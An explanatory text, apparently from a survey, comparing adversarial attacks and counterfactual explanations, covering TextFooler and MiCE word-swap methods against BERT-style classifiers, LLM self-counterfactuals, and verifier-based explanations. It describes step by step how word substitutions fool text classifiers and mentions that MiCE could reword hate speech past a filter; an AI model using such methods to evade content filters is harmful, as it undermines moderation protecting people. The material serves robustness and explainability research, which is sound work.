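A neural network first turns each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The class score has a gradient with respect to these numbers, but a small step in the direction it gives almost always ends at a point that doesn't match any word. Suppose the embedding of "good" is (2.0, 1.0) and the nearest other word, "decent", is at (1.6, 1.5). A PGD step might lead to (1.9, 0.9), and rounding to the nearest word just gives "good" again. Reaching "decent" takes a much longer jump, over which the gradient may no longer approximate the change in score well.

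Trying every combination of words is not feasible. A sentence of 20 words with 50 possible replacements for each has 51²⁰ versions, or about 10³⁴. TextFooler and MiCE both shorten the search by estimating which words influence the prediction most, editing those first, and stopping soon after the classifier's prediction changes.

### How TextFooler searches

TextFooler needs the classifier's probabilities but not its gradients. It works as follows:

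1. Delete each word in turn and record how much the probability of the current label falls. If the deletion changes the label by itself, add the rise in the new label's probability.
2. Sort the words by this number and leave out function words such as "the" and "when".
3. For the most influential word, collect up to 50 near-synonyms. These are the words with the closest embeddings, taken from a set of embeddings that places synonyms near one another.
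4. Keep only candidates that are the same part of speech as the original word.
5. Put each candidate into the sentence, and discard it if a separate network that compares whole sentences rates the new one as too different.
6. If any remaining candidate changes the prediction, return the one that keeps the sentence most similar. Otherwise insert the candidate that lowers the current label's probability most, and go back to step 3 with the next word.

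Much of the attack's effect comes from using the ranking to choose which words to change. Jin and colleagues attacked BERT, a widely used language network, on one-sentence film reviews and reduced its accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%. When they changed the same share of words but chose them at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%.

### How MiCE searches

MiCE answers a question such as "why positive and not negative?" by editing the text until the classifier predicts "negative". It gets its new words from T5, a language network that can fill gaps in a text. The first stage prepares T5 for the task:

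1. Take a training text and hide between 20% and 55% of its words, choosing those with the largest gradients.
2. Put the text's label in front of it, and train T5 to restore the hidden words. T5 thereby learns which words go with which label.

In the second stage, MiCE edits the text whose prediction needs explaining:

3. Put the target label in front of the text, hide a share of the most influential words, and let T5 fill the gaps in 15 different ways.
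4. Obtain the classifier's prediction for every version. Repeat with other shares between 0% and 55%, using a binary search to find the smallest share that is enough.
5. Stop if some version receives the target label. Otherwise keep the three most promising versions and edit them again, for up to three rounds.

The gradient only determines where to edit, and T5 proposes the words. The method is slow. Every round after the first produces 180 versions (three texts × four shares × 15 fillings), and explaining one long film review takes about 15 seconds.

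### One review, two edits

In this invented example, a classifier gives the review "A gripping thriller with a superb final act" a 90% probability of being positive.

TextFooler deletes each word in turn. The probability falls to 62% without "superb" and to 71% without "gripping", and deleting any other word hardly changes it. The attack therefore starts with "superb". None of its near-synonyms changes the prediction, but "splendid" lowers the probability most, to 78%, so the attack keeps it. The attack then replaces "gripping" with "compelling". The probability drops to 45%, the prediction changes and the search ends.

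MiCE puts "negative" in front of the review and hides 27.5% of its eight words, or two words, "gripping" and "superb". One of the fillings, "tedious" and "laughable", changes the prediction. MiCE then hides only "superb", but none of the 15 fillings changes the prediction, so it returns the version with two changes.

| Text | Probability of "positive" | A reader's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A gripping thriller with a superb final act. | 90% | positive |
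| A compelling thriller with a splendid final act. (TextFooler) | 45% | positive |
| A tedious thriller with a laughable final act. (MiCE) | 8% | negative |

The attack and the explanation differ in what the edited sentence means to a reader. Both methods changed the same two words, so flip rate and edit size don't distinguish them.

### Flip rate, edit size and fluency

Jin and colleagues measured edit size as the share of words replaced. Ross and colleagues divided the total number of insertions, deletions and replacements by the number of words in the original. TextFooler's flip rates below cover only texts that BERT had labelled correctly. Ross and colleagues used MiCE to explain predictions by RoBERTa, a later network of the same type as BERT.

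| Method | Texts | Flip rate | Edit size |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | long film reviews (IMDB) | 85.0% | 6.1% |
| TextFooler | one-sentence film reviews (MR) | 86.6% | 16.7% |
| TextFooler | business reviews (Yelp) | 93.2% | 13.9% |
| MiCE | long film reviews (IMDB) | 100% | 17.3% |
| MiCE | forum posts on six topics (Newsgroups) | 99.2% | 26.1% |
| MiCE | reading-comprehension questions (RACE) | 91.5% | 33.1% |

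On IMDB, MiCE made edits nearly three times as large. That may be because turning praise into criticism takes more word changes than fooling a classifier, but the two methods targeted different classifiers, so the comparison is rough.

MiCE's flip rate is a poor measure of the quality of its edits. Without the first stage, which trains T5, it still flipped 99.5% of the IMDB predictions, but its edits covered 36.0% of the text instead of 17.3%. With enough attempts, the search nearly always finds an edit that flips the prediction, and training T5 mainly makes the edits smaller.

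To measure fluency, Ross and colleagues compared how hard it is for a language model to predict each word from the others before and after the edit. A ratio of 1 means the edited text is as natural as the original, and MiCE's average ratios were between 0.97 and 0.98. Human judges rated the grammar of one-sentence reviews altered by TextFooler at 4.01 out of 5, compared with 4.22 for the originals.

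MiCE's edits were also about as large as people's edits. In 76 IMDB reviews that people had rewritten to reverse the opinion, the human edits covered 14.9% of the text and MiCE's covered 17.9%. However, MiCE changed only about 30% of the words that people changed. This low overlap is not a defect, because MiCE edited what influenced the classifier rather than what people considered decisive.

### Did the attack preserve the meaning?

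An attack reveals a fault only if the original label still fits the altered text. Jin and colleagues had human judges check 100 altered film reviews, and the judges' labels for the altered and original versions agreed in 92% of cases. They also rated the pairs' similarity at 0.91 on average, on a scale from 0 ("dissimilar") to 1 ("similar").

Later studies were less favourable. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, objected that people may call two sentences similar just because most of the words match. They instead asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, and TextFooler averaged 3.28 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). In one review, TextFooler had changed a "riveting" film to a "baffling" one, and a classifier that then switches from positive to negative may be right. *BERT is Robust! A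 Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) also reports that, for several attacks, crowdworkers tended to disagree that the new word preserved the meaning, whether or not they saw the surrounding text.

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, ran the largest of these tests, with 378 readers and nine attacks that swap words in reviews. Readers correctly labelled 88.8% of the original texts and 71.9% of the altered ones. Their accuracy was 85.9% for TextFooler, not significantly different from the originals, but 55.4% for BAE and CLARE, little better than guessing. BAE and CLARE use a language model to propose words that fit the context, which can change the meaning because "superb" and "awful" fit equally well after "the acting is". MiCE finds words in much the same way, but a change of meaning is welcome in a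 counterfactual explanation.

These findings are compatible, because a reader can still see that a review is positive after its meaning has shifted. Readers in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues gave TextFooler only 2.47 out of 4 for preserving meaning, and suspected that a computer had altered 61.5% of its texts, compared with 21.4% of the originals. Finding faults in a sentiment classifier only requires that readers still see the same sentiment, but an attacker who wants a fake news story to stay convincing has to meet a higher standard.

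Morris and colleagues then made TextFooler's similarity requirements much stricter and added a grammar checker. The average rating for how well the attack preserved the meaning of one-sentence reviews rose from 3.37 to 4.18, but the flip rate fell from 86.6% to 10.6%. Some of the lost flips probably didn't reveal faults in the classifier, but others may have, because the strict limits also exclude many acceptable synonyms. The stricter attack still found clear faults. One review advised people to skip the film and buy the soundtrack, and changing "film" to "films" made BERT label it positive.

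### What a developer learns from each kind of flip

If a reader would give both versions of a text the same label but the classifier gives them different ones, the classifier is wrong about at least one. In the thriller example, the developer learns that the prediction depends on the reviewer's choice of synonym, but not what the classifier counts as a bad review, since "compelling" is not a criticism. Such a fault is harder to repair than to find. BERT's accuracy under a new attack rose from 11.5% to 18.7% when Jin and colleagues added altered reviews with their correct labels to its training data, but Morris and colleagues found no significant improvement in a similar test.

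When an edit changes a text's meaning and flips the prediction, it shows what the classifier treats as evidence. The developer can be fairly content if that evidence is words such as "tedious" and "laughable", but the edit is more useful when the evidence is unexpected. In one favourable IMDB review, MiCE changed only the rating at the end, from 7/10 to 4/10, and the classifier's prediction switched to negative although the rest of the review was still full of praise.

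Ross and colleagues checked whether this was a pattern. They took 902 reviews in which MiCE had edited at most 5% of the text and compared how often it removed or inserted each word with how often the word occurs in all reviews. When the target was "negative", the words it removed most disproportionately were "10/10", "8/10" and "7/10". When the target was "positive", "4/10" topped the list. This is good evidence that the classifier gives ratings a lot of weight. Swapping the ratings in many reviews and leaving the rest of the text alone would show how often a rating outweighs everything else.

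The 7/10 example also shows that MiCE does not guarantee a change of meaning. Its search requires only that the classifier's prediction change, and many readers would still call the edited review positive. So an explanation method can produce something close to an adversarial example. The reverse happened when TextFooler, an attack, replaced "riveting" with "baffling" and produced something close to an explanation. Ross and colleagues warn that people could misuse MiCE to reword hate speech so that a filter misses it.

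For a developer, both kinds of flip can count as explanations, because both show what the prediction depends on. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which tests explanations of language models by editing the prompt and measuring the effect, gives an example that preserves meaning. A language model misstated the range of a piece of code, and renaming two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" changed how often it did so. The new names don't change what the code does, so the flip exposes a fault and points to its cause, since the model was apparently relying on the names. An ordinary user who wants to know why a filter rejected her message would learn more from an edit that changes the meaning.

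### Asking a language model for its own counterfactual

A large language model can write a counterfactual for its own answer without any search. Suppose it predicts that a 60-year-old man with a blood pressure of 135 has a high risk of heart disease. If a user asks what would have changed its answer, it may reply that it would have predicted a low risk if his blood pressure were 110. Anyone can test this claim by giving the model the case with that change in a new conversation.

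Whether 110 is the smallest sufficient change is harder to determine, because nobody can try every possible text. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, solved this problem by putting small tables into words. Each case had two to four features, such as a person's age and education, and each dataset contained every combination of their values, between 1,600 and 1,936 in all. They obtained a model's prediction for every combination, so they knew exactly which one was the nearest with a different prediction. They then asked seven models for counterfactuals, first without further conditions and then with the instruction to make the smallest change that would work:

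| Measure | Plain request | Request for the smallest change |
|---|---|---|
| flip rate on the income data, average of seven models | 97.1% | 36.3% |
| exact nearest counterfactual found, average of all models and datasets | 2.9% | 14.9% |
| OpenAI's o3: overshoot on income, house prices and heart disease | 0.16, 0.42, 0.50 | 0.02, 0.01, 0.02 |

The overshoot is how far an edit goes beyond the nearest counterfactual, as a share of the greatest distance in the dataset. It covers only the edits that changed the prediction. With the plain request, the models mostly made changes so large that they were almost certain to change the prediction. When o3 had to turn a cheaper house into one worth more than $1.5 million, it chose the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time. When the models were asked for the smallest change, most of their edits stopped short of the decision boundary. Following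 such advice would not alter the prediction, so it would mislead a patient more than an exaggerated change would. An exhaustive search of the same tables finds the nearest counterfactual every time.

Mayne and colleagues ruled out two simple causes, unstable predictions and poor arithmetic. Llama 3.3 70B's predictions on the income data were stable, and 91.4% of its failed edits also failed under all 50 rewordings of the question. Arithmetic was not always the obstacle, since o3 compared distances correctly in all 1,000 tests. It seems more likely that the models fail because they don't try to predict their own answers. The researchers found no such attempt in 30 written chains of reasoning from one DeepSeek model, but telling it to make these predictions raised its flip rate only from 21.4% to 23.3%. The seven models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better, although the more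 capable models in the study had no clear advantage.

On ordinary text, the flip rate depends heavily on the task. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, tested seven models on six datasets. When simply asked to edit one-sentence film reviews so that their own prediction changed, five of the seven models succeeded at least 92% of the time, but the successful edits altered between 42% and 72% of the text. On school mathematics problems, models had to rewrite each problem so that its answer became a given number, and with a similarly plain request the flip rate never exceeded 13%. In one case the target was 25, the correct answer to the rewritten problem was 22, and the model answered 26. When the models first had to identify the parts of the problem that had led to their answer, one Mistral model's flip rate rose from 0% to over 70%,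 but no other model's was above 10%.

Many of the failures with the plain request disappeared when the earlier conversation stayed in the model's context during the test. The same Mistral model's flip rate on the mathematics problems rose from 0% to 86%. That conversation contains the target number, so the model can repeat it without solving the problem. The test is therefore fair only in a new conversation.

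Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten Llama and Qwen models on film reviews and on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The flip rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. On film reviews, it rose from 3% for the smallest Llama model to 82% for the largest, and from 17% to 94% for Qwen. In Dehghanighobadi and colleagues' results, the larger Llama model also beat the smaller one on all six datasets, although they write that smaller models tended to do better.

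The largest models' edits to film reviews covered about 12% and 22% of the text, roughly the same as MiCE's 17% on similar reviews. This does not contradict the results on tables. Replacing praise with criticism would flip almost any competent sentiment classifier's prediction, so a model can make such an edit without using any information specific to itself. The edits may also be small without being the smallest possible, which is unknown for free text.

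Kalyvas and colleagues also tried a prompt that made the model list the decisive words before editing them. In 15 of 20 comparisons, this prompt produced the edits that best matched the passages people had marked as evidence. But on film reviews, it lowered the largest Qwen model's flip rate from 94% to 83% and raised the largest Llama model's from 82% to 89%. The prompt made the explanations look more reasonable to people without reliably making them more accurate. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) points out that neither flip rate nor similarity measures whether people can use an explanation to predict what the model will do next.

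Language models fail much less often when their edits are part of a search. In iFlip (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026), a language model edits a text to change the prediction of a separate BERT classifier. If the edit fails, the model tries again with feedback, such as the classifier's confidence, a list of influential words or a written critique. With a small model as the editor, a single attempt changed 58.5% of the predictions on IMDB reviews, while repeated attempts with written critiques changed 98.4% and stayed closer to the original text. On news articles, a larger model's success rate rose from 41.6% to 90.0%, but the edited articles were less similar to the originals. The loop has to stop at the first success, as it does in TextFooler, because further editing sometimes changed the prediction back.

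## Logical explanations: finding sufficient features by searching for counterexamples

The methods so far show an altered input or a map of the changes. Logical explanation methods instead propose a set of features as the reason for a prediction, then search for an input that has those features but gets a different prediction. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, proved that knowing all the explanations of a prediction is enough to work out all the ways to overturn it, and vice versa.

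### Sufficient sets and flip sets

Suppose a bank approves a loan if the applicant has a steady job and no debts, or has a guarantor. If a, b and c stand for the three conditions, the rule is (a AND b) OR c. An applicant who meets all three has the input (1, 1, 1), and the bank approves her.

A sufficient explanation is a set of features that guarantees the prediction as long as they keep their values, even if the other features change. It must also be minimal, meaning that removing any feature breaks the guarantee. This applicant's approval has two sufficient explanations, {a, b} and {c}. A minimal explanation may not be the smallest one, since {a, b} is minimal but {c} has fewer features.

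This guarantee is stronger than that of CEM's pertinent positives, which only have to preserve the prediction when the rest of the image is blank.

A flip set is a set of features whose change can overturn the prediction while the others stay fixed. A minimal flip set is called a contrastive explanation. In the loan example, losing only the guarantor does not change the prediction, because the job and the lack of debts still secure the loan. The minimal flip sets are {a, c} and {b, c}. The size of the smallest flip set is also the ℓ0 distance to the nearest input with a different prediction, as *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) makes explicit.

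Every sufficient explanation shares at least one feature with every flip set. If {a, b} shared none with some flip set, changing that flip set would overturn the prediction while a and b kept their values, so {a, b} would not be sufficient after all. In fact, the minimal sets of each kind are exactly the minimal sets that "hit" every set of the other kind. This gives a way to compute each list from the other:

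- From {a, b} and {c}, take one feature each. The possible choices are {a, c} and {b, c}, which are the flip sets.
- From {a, c} and {b, c}, take one feature each. Taking c both times gives {c}, and taking a and b gives {a, b}. The other two choices contain c and something superfluous, so they drop out.

Ignatiev and colleagues proved a version of the duality that does not start from a particular applicant. Their explanations include feature values, so the explanations of approval are {a = 1, b = 1} and {c = 1}. Their counterexamples are minimal sets of values that guarantee a different prediction, here {a = 0, c = 0} and {b = 0, c = 0}. Every explanation contradicts every counterexample on at least one feature. The overview *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) treats this as a separate result from the duality for a single input, which builds on Reiter's work on diagnosing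 faulty systems. The two results differ for an applicant without a guarantor, whose input is (1, 1, 0). Only {a, b} explains her approval, and her minimal flip sets are {a} and {b}.

A counterexample in this sense is a generalised adversarial example that needs no starting input and can leave some features open. To obtain an adversarial example for a given input, Ignatiev and colleagues take the nearest counterexample and copy the values of the open features from the input. For the input (1, 1, 1), the counterexample {a = 0, c = 0} gives the adversarial example (0, 1, 0).

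### Refuting one candidate after another

The duality also leads to an algorithm for models too complicated to read. It relies on a solver, a program that either finds an input satisfying a set of logical conditions or proves that none exists. For the bank's rule, it could run like this:

1. The algorithm first proposes the empty set. The solver refutes it with a refused applicant, (0, 0, 0). After removing the values that are not needed for the refusal, the algorithm stores the counterexample {b = 0, c = 0}.
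2. The smallest sets that contradict this counterexample are {b = 1} and {c = 1}. Suppose the algorithm tries {b = 1}. The solver refutes it with (0, 1, 0), which reduces to {a = 0, c = 0}.
3. {c = 1} contradicts both counterexamples. The solver proves that no refused applicant has a guarantor, so the algorithm saves {c = 1} as an explanation.
4. The only other minimal set that contradicts both is {a = 1, b = 1}. The solver confirms it, no candidates remain, and the algorithm stops.

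Both the solver's task and the search for the smallest candidate are NP-hard, and the lists can be very long. Suppose the bank accepted anyone who met both conditions in at least one of 20 non-overlapping pairs. An applicant who met all 40 conditions would have 20 sufficient explanations but 2²⁰ (more than a million) minimal flip sets.

Ignatiev and colleagues tested the algorithm on small networks that tell handwritten 5s from 6s. They made every pixel either black or white and let only a hand-picked patch vary, with 20 pixels in an image of a 5 and 7 in an image of a 6. The 5 had 20 explanations of one pixel each and a single counterexample, which reversed all 20 pixels and made the network answer "6". The duality requires this, because a counterexample must reverse at least one pixel from every explanation, and here each explanation is a different pixel. The explanations are correct but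 not very informative, since each is a single pixel with no reason to prefer it to the other 19. The counterexample is easier to interpret because it shows the whole stroke that separates the two digits.

### Limiting the search to nearby inputs

Exact methods of this kind could handle only networks with a few tens of ReLUs, the units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, made the guarantee weaker and cheaper to check. A set of features S now has to guarantee the prediction c only within a distance ε of the input v:

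for every x with ‖x − v‖ ≤ ε and xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S, f(x) = c

Finding a violation of this condition is the same task as finding an adversarial example when some features may not change. (These papers count any input with a different prediction, whatever its true label.) Existing programs that check a network's robustness can therefore compute explanations:

1. Start with every feature fixed.
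2. Free one more feature and search for an adversarial example within ε that changes only the freed features.
3. If one exists, fix the feature again. If none exists, leave it free.
4. Go through the remaining features in the same way. Those still fixed at the end are the explanation.

The loan model from earlier sections scores applicants by 2 × income + savings − 4, in units of £10,000. An applicant with an income of £25,000 and savings of £15,000 scores 2.5, so the bank approves her. With ε = 1, each freed feature can move by up to £10,000. If only savings are free, the score can fall only to 1.5, so savings can stay free. If income is then freed too, the score can fall to −0.5, so the algorithm fixes income again. The explanation is {income}. As long as her income stays at £25,000, no change in savings of up to £10,000 can make the bank reject her.

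If the algorithm had started with income, the worst score would have been 0.5, and the explanation would have been {savings}. Both explanations are correct and minimal, and neither shows that the feature it omits is unimportant. The duality still holds within ε, so the only minimal flip set is {income, savings}. *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (2024) uses this restricted duality to list explanations of both kinds.

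The explanation also depends on ε. With ε = 0.5, the score cannot fall below 1 even if both features are free, so the explanation is the empty set. With ε = 3, freeing savings alone could lower the score to −0.5, so both features must stay fixed.

Huang and Marques-Silva applied the method to 45 networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. Each network has 300 ReLUs, more than ten times as many as the largest networks that earlier exact methods could explain. But each has only five input features, so an explanation needs five searches.

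### Why a failed attack proves nothing

An ordinary attack could carry out the search in step 2, and if it succeeds, its answer is final because anyone can check the altered input. If it fails, an adversarial example may still exist. Take a network with one feature and the score

f(x) = 1 − 20 · max(0, x − 0.9)

At x = 0.5 the score is 1 and the gradient is zero, so PGD does not move, even though the score at x = 1 is −1. Random starting points would help, since about one in ten lands above 0.9, but with hundreds of features the region containing counterexamples can be a far smaller share of the space. The evidence from Mądry and colleagues that PGD seldom misses a much better attack may be enough for a security test, but it cannot support the claim that a set of features guarantees a prediction.

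A complete search determines whether the prediction can change. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes the general principle: a verifier looks for an input that violates a property, and if it can show that there is none, it has proved the property. In the example, the verifier can treat the two states of the ReLU separately. Up to x = 0.9, the score is always 1. Above 0.9, it equals 19 − 20x, which is lowest at the largest allowed x. If x can reach 1, the search returns x = 1 as a counterexample. If x can reach only 0.94, the lowest score is 0.2, which proves that the prediction cannot change.

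Every ReLU can double the number of cases. Twenty ReLUs give about a million combinations, and 300 give about 10⁹⁰. Practical verifiers use branch-and-bound to avoid checking them all. They first compute a quick-to-compute lower bound on the score over the whole region, and they split a ReLU into its two cases only if this bound is not positive. The worst case is still exponential, so verifiers stop after a time limit.

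If the verifier runs out of time, it has found neither a counterexample nor a proof. Huang and Marques-Silva then keep the feature fixed, as if an adversarial example existed. The explanation remains sufficient but may contain unnecessary features.

### From 20 ReLUs to 230,000

Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VeriX*, applied this approach to images. VeriX changes each pixel on its own to see how much the network's confidence reacts, and then tries to free the least sensitive pixels first. The following results are averages for handwritten digits of 784 pixels, each of which could change by up to 5%. The network had 20 ReLUs:

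| Search | Order of pixels | Pixels in the explanation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| complete | by sensitivity | 181 | 175 s |
| complete | random | 294 | 157 s |
| bounds only | by sensitivity | 331 | 106 s |

The last row uses a verifier that computes bounds but never splits a ReLU. It is faster and its guarantees are just as reliable, but it leaves many harmless pixels in the explanation because it cannot prove them harmless. VeriX could handle networks with about 51,000 and 106,000 ReLUs only with this weaker verifier, taking roughly half an hour and two and a half hours per image, respectively.

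Wu and colleagues also compared VeriX with Anchors, an older method that picks image regions meant to be almost sufficient. When they combined each Anchors explanation with parts of 1,000 other digits, only 37% of the explanations kept the prediction every time. They list VeriX as 100% robust, but its guarantee covers changes of up to 5% per pixel, while pasting in another digit can turn black pixels white. The comparison therefore does not show how VeriX would have done on the test used for Anchors.

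A successor called VeriX+, described in *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024), produces smaller explanations in less time, partly by testing many pixels at once. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, went further with a method called FaVeX. It tries a short PGD attack before every proof, since a successful attack makes the proof unnecessary. If this fails, a second attack starts from the image that came closest to flipping in the previous search and changes only the newly freed pixels. These are the averages for digits:

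| ReLUs in the network | ε | Pixels in the explanation | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | 71 | 21 s |
| 100 | 0.2 | 83 | 48 s |
| about 25,000 | 0.25 | 255 | 10 min |
| about 230,000 | 0.25 | 457 | 74 min |

The last row averages only three images, and the explanation covers more than half of each. The two larger networks were trained in a way that makes them easier to verify, so an ordinary network of the same size would probably take longer.

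On the largest network, the standard procedure took about four hours per digit and found no counterexamples. It kept 452 pixels, all because the verifier ran out of time, so the explanation did not show which pixels matter and which were merely hard to check. De Palma and colleagues therefore changed the definition for the larger networks. FaVeX leaves undecided pixels free during later searches, so the attack can change more pixels. FaVeX then found counterexamples for 207 pixels and left 249 undecided. Fixing both groups still guarantees the prediction, but changing one of the 207 may flip it only if undecided pixels change too. Which group a pixel ends up in also depends on the search order.

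*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) uses attacks to find features that must be kept and proofs to find features that can be freed. If an attack succeeds when only one feature is freed, that feature is a flip set by itself, so every sufficient explanation must contain it. Attacks can identify many such features in parallel. Freeing features in parallel is unsafe because, as in the loan example, income and savings each pass the test alone but fail together. FAME therefore bounds how much each feature could lower the score and frees as many features as it can while keeping the total of their bounds within the margin. The applicant's margin is 2.5, and the bounds are 2 for income and 1 for savings, so only one of the two can be freed.

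On a small network for traffic signs, FAME returned explanations averaging 322 pixels in 7 seconds, compared with 338 pixels in 185 seconds for VeriX+. On another of the four networks, FAME's explanations were larger, at 333 pixels against 313, although Boumazouza and colleagues write that they are consistently smaller. FAME's bounds can also miss pixels that could safely be freed. When VeriX+ followed FAME with a complete search on one of the digit networks, the explanation shrank from 122 pixels to 114 and the time rose from 6 seconds to 34.

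*On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (2021) had earlier combined attacks and proofs for text. It looks for the sufficient set of words with the lowest total weight. Batches of sparse attacks find sets of words that flip the prediction when changed, and the sufficient set must include at least one word from each.

### A flipped input that nobody has to see

All these methods use the attack to test an explanation, and they show the user only the features that pass. The counterexample therefore does not have to be plausible, sparse or meaningful to a person. An invisible perturbation makes a poor counterfactual image, but if it changes the prediction, it refutes the claim that a set of pixels guarantees that prediction.

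For every pixel it keeps in an explanation, VeriX stores an altered image that changes the model's prediction, without extra computation. Wu and colleagues call these images counterfactual explanations, but they are unlikely to help a viewer much when each pixel can change by only 5%. Wu and colleagues suggest that the black background pixels in an explanation rule out other digits, because a white stroke there could turn a 2 into a 0 or a 3. A 5% change can't produce a white stroke on a black background, so the changed predictions they found must come from fainter changes.

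Implausible inputs affect the explanation even if nobody sees them. The verifier checks every image within ε, including noise patterns no scanner would produce, and a single one that flips the prediction is enough to keep a pixel in the explanation. This is probably one reason the explanations are so large. Wu and colleagues propose choosing ε so that the flipped images stay within the data distribution, but a small ε only keeps them close to the original, which is also true of ordinary adversarial examples. A verifier that searched only realistic images might return much smaller explanations, but it would need an exact description of which images are realistic.

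## Competing accounts of what separates an explanation from an attack

A verifier can treat every changed prediction alike, because any of them refutes a claimed guarantee, but someone who shows the altered input to a customer has to know whether it explains the model or merely fools it. The main accounts of the difference agree that searching for a counterfactual explanation is mathematically similar to searching for an adversarial example, but they disagree about what this implies.

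### Four accounts

Wachter and colleagues treat an adversarial attack as a counterfactual explanation with two faults. Its distance measure favours small changes to many features, and its altered images lie slightly outside the space of real images. They consider coming from a possible world at least as important for a counterfactual as being close to the original input.

In this account, what counts as an explanation does not depend on whether the new prediction is correct. Wachter and colleagues start from the theory of knowledge, where a counterfactual can describe what a belief depends on even if the belief is false. In one of their examples, a woman trusts a man more because he is a Capricorn. "If he were not a Capricorn, she would trust him less" explains her trust, although star signs have nothing to do with honesty.

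Browne and Swift accept the equivalence but don't think that changing too many features or producing impossible inputs is what separates an attack from an explanation. The one-pixel attack changes as few features as possible and still explains nothing. Adversarial images can also exist in the physical world, since they can still work when printed and photographed with a poor camera. Browne and Swift conclude that changing features to reverse a decision explains it only if those features mean something to the listener. A counterfactual that changes an applicant's race explains a hiring decision, even if it mainly gives the applicant grounds to reject that decision.

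For image networks, they would like counterfactuals about hidden units with a known meaning. In their invented example, a network would have labelled a building as a car if the unit that responds to hubcaps had had an activation of 0.87 instead of 0.32. They admit that such units seem to be the exception, since one real unit responds to cats and foxes but also to cars.

In their review *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020) argue that the two terms are not interchangeable because attackers and explainers have different goals. An attacker often wants an imperceptible change that produces a confident error, far beyond the decision boundary. An explainer wants a few realistic changes that the person can carry out and that respect cause and effect. For example, an explanation that adds a new degree must also increase the person's age. *Countering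 Overfitting with Counterfactual Examples* (2025) draws a similar distinction more briefly, saying that attackers want to harm the model while explainers want to understand it.

Freiesleben looks for a definition that does not depend on anyone's purpose. Given a model f, an input x and a distance d, he defines three kinds of altered input:

- An alternative is any x′ that receives a different prediction from x.
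- A counterfactual is an alternative at the smallest possible distance from x.
- An adversarial is an alternative within a chosen distance ε of x that the model misclassifies, so f(x′) differs from the true label of x′.

On this definition, a synonym swap that changes a sentiment classifier's label is adversarial if readers would keep the original label. Freiesleben considers misclassification the essential difference and closeness the lesser one. An explanation that changes the input slightly more than necessary may still be useful, but an input that the model classifies correctly is not an attack.

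The loan applicant from earlier sections earns £10,000 and has £5,000 in savings. If only her income can change, the bank's model approves her from £17,500 upwards. Suppose that ε allows changes of up to £10,000, and that people with her savings really repay only above a certain income:

| Income needed to repay | Altered income of £17,500 | Altered income of £19,000 |
|---|---|---|
| £15,000 | counterfactual only | neither |
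| £20,000 | counterfactual and adversarial | adversarial only |

The same search finds £17,500 in both rows, and only a fact about borrowers determines whether the result is also adversarial. The £19,000 entry in the bottom row is a counterexample to the claim that adversarials are simply the misclassified counterfactuals, which is how *Counterfactual Training* summarises Freiesleben's view.

### A classifier that is never wrong

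Freiesleben's main argument for distinguishing counterfactuals from adversarial examples is a thought experiment about an image classifier that gives the true label to every image that has one. A search that starts from a 3 can still find a similar image that the classifier labels 9, so counterfactuals exist, but adversarial examples don't because the classifier never makes a mistake.

Freiesleben's argument works if misclassification is part of what "adversarial example" means. Browne and Swift include it when they describe adversarial examples in words, but their formal definition requires only that the class change. Their equivalence is therefore between the search for adversarial examples and the search for counterfactual explanations. Freiesleben's argument is about what those searches find, so both accounts can be right.

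The nearest image with a changed label might also be a scrawl halfway between a 3 and a 9. If people cannot agree on what it shows, it has no true label, so the classifier cannot be wrong about it. The argument still holds, but the scrawl would make a poor explanation, so a classifier without adversarial examples can still produce poor counterfactuals.

Freiesleben also has to explain why the same search mostly produces errors on photographs but acceptable advice on loan forms. He argues that training photographs cover a tiny part of the space of possible images, and that those of different classes lie far apart. The nearest image with another label therefore probably lies where the network has learned little and its predictions are unreliable. Loan data have fewer features with simpler relations between them, and explainers often add constraints that keep the result near real data.

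He objects to the account based on aims because the same altered input can serve different aims. An attacker may want a realistic input because it is harder to detect, and someone may ask for an explanation to cheat. The review by Verma and colleagues inadvertently supports his objection. Of the 29 explanation algorithms in its main table, only eleven keep the result near the data manifold and only three respect causal relations. Attackers have meanwhile adopted some of these requirements. *TabAttackBench* (2025) describes one attack on tabular data that keeps every record within the constraints of its dataset and another that preserves the dependencies between features. The account based on aims describes the habits of two research communities around 2020 better than it describes their results.

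### Does a counterfactual have to be the nearest one?

Freiesleben requires a counterfactual to be as close as possible to the original input because a more distant one can include changes that don't affect the model's decision. He imagines two altered loan applications, both of which the model would approve, but one also changes the applicant's gender from female to male. Anyone who saw only that one would think that gender had affected the decision.

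The nearest counterfactual is also more informative than one that is merely close because, as *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) points out, it guarantees that every closer input keeps the old prediction. For the loan applicant, DeepFool's change of (0.6, 0.3) has an ℓ2 length of 0.67, so no shorter change to her income and savings would get her the loan. Practical methods search locally, so they usually provide only a close counterfactual, without this guarantee.

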